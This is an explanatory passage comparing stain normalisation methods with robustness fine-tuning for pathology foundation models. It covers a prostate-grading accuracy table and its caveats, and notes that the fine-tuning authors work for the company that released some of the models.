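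*Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) found that after Macenko normalisation, the features of every model it tested depended less on which slide a patch came from. They also depended less on the disease, though this change was smaller. Losing some disease information is reasonable if differences between hospitals would otherwise mislead the classifier, but not if all the slides come from a single laboratory with consistent staining.

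Overall accuracy can hide such an exchange. In *Histopathology Image Normalization via Latent Manifold Compaction*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on prostate biopsies and tested them on tissue from prostate operations. Pathologists grade this cancer by the pattern of its glands, and grade 4 is more aggressive than grade 3. StainFuser is a normaliser that generates new pictures. Zhang and colleagues' own method trains a network to produce the same features for a patch when the amount of each dye varies from half to double. The table shows the share of patches labelled correctly, leaving out three rarer patterns of grade 4.

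| Tissue | No normalisation | Macenko | StainFuser | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.9% | 12.6% | 65.4% | 44.3% |
| Grade 3 | 0.1% | 57.8% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
| Grade 4, poorly formed glands | 99.9% | 37.3% | 79.7% | 54.3% |
| All patches | 10.8% | 25.4% | 29.1% | 45.7% |

Without normalisation, the classifier labelled nearly everything as grade 4 with poorly formed glands, so its 99.9% in that row does not reflect an ability to recognise that class. With StainFuser, it scored higher overall than with Macenko's method and recognised far more benign tissue, but it misclassified almost all of grade 3. The figures don't separate the grade 3 patches it labelled benign, which would be missed cancer, from those it gave the wrong grade. The test tissue also came from only 18 patients.

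Matched pairs of images show the same tissue in different colours, so they can separate colour differences caused by the scanner or stain from those caused by the tissue. Laboratories can make these pairs by scanning the same slide on two machines or by staining neighbouring slices differently. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses such pairs to adjust foundation models after their main training. In principle, this teaches a model to ignore a scanner's tint but not dark nuclei, although it can only cover the scanners and stains in the matched set.

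Fine-tuning the foundation model can work much better than recolouring its input. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models and raised their average score from 0.72 to 0.87 on the same kind of robustness index that Kömen and colleagues used. Before fine-tuning, the features of Phikon-v2 grouped lymph-node patches by medical centre and not at all by whether they contained cancer. Afterwards, the features grouped the patches mainly by cancer, even though the fine-tuning had used no slides from those centres. The researchers work for Waiv, a company that released two of the fine-tuned models.

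Filiot and colleagues report no trade-off between robustness and performance. This holds for their combined ranking, in which every model improved, but a few models did slightly worse on one of the three sets of tasks. A hospital choosing between a normaliser and an adjusted model would also need to know how many cancers each one misses, counted separately by disease and laboratory.
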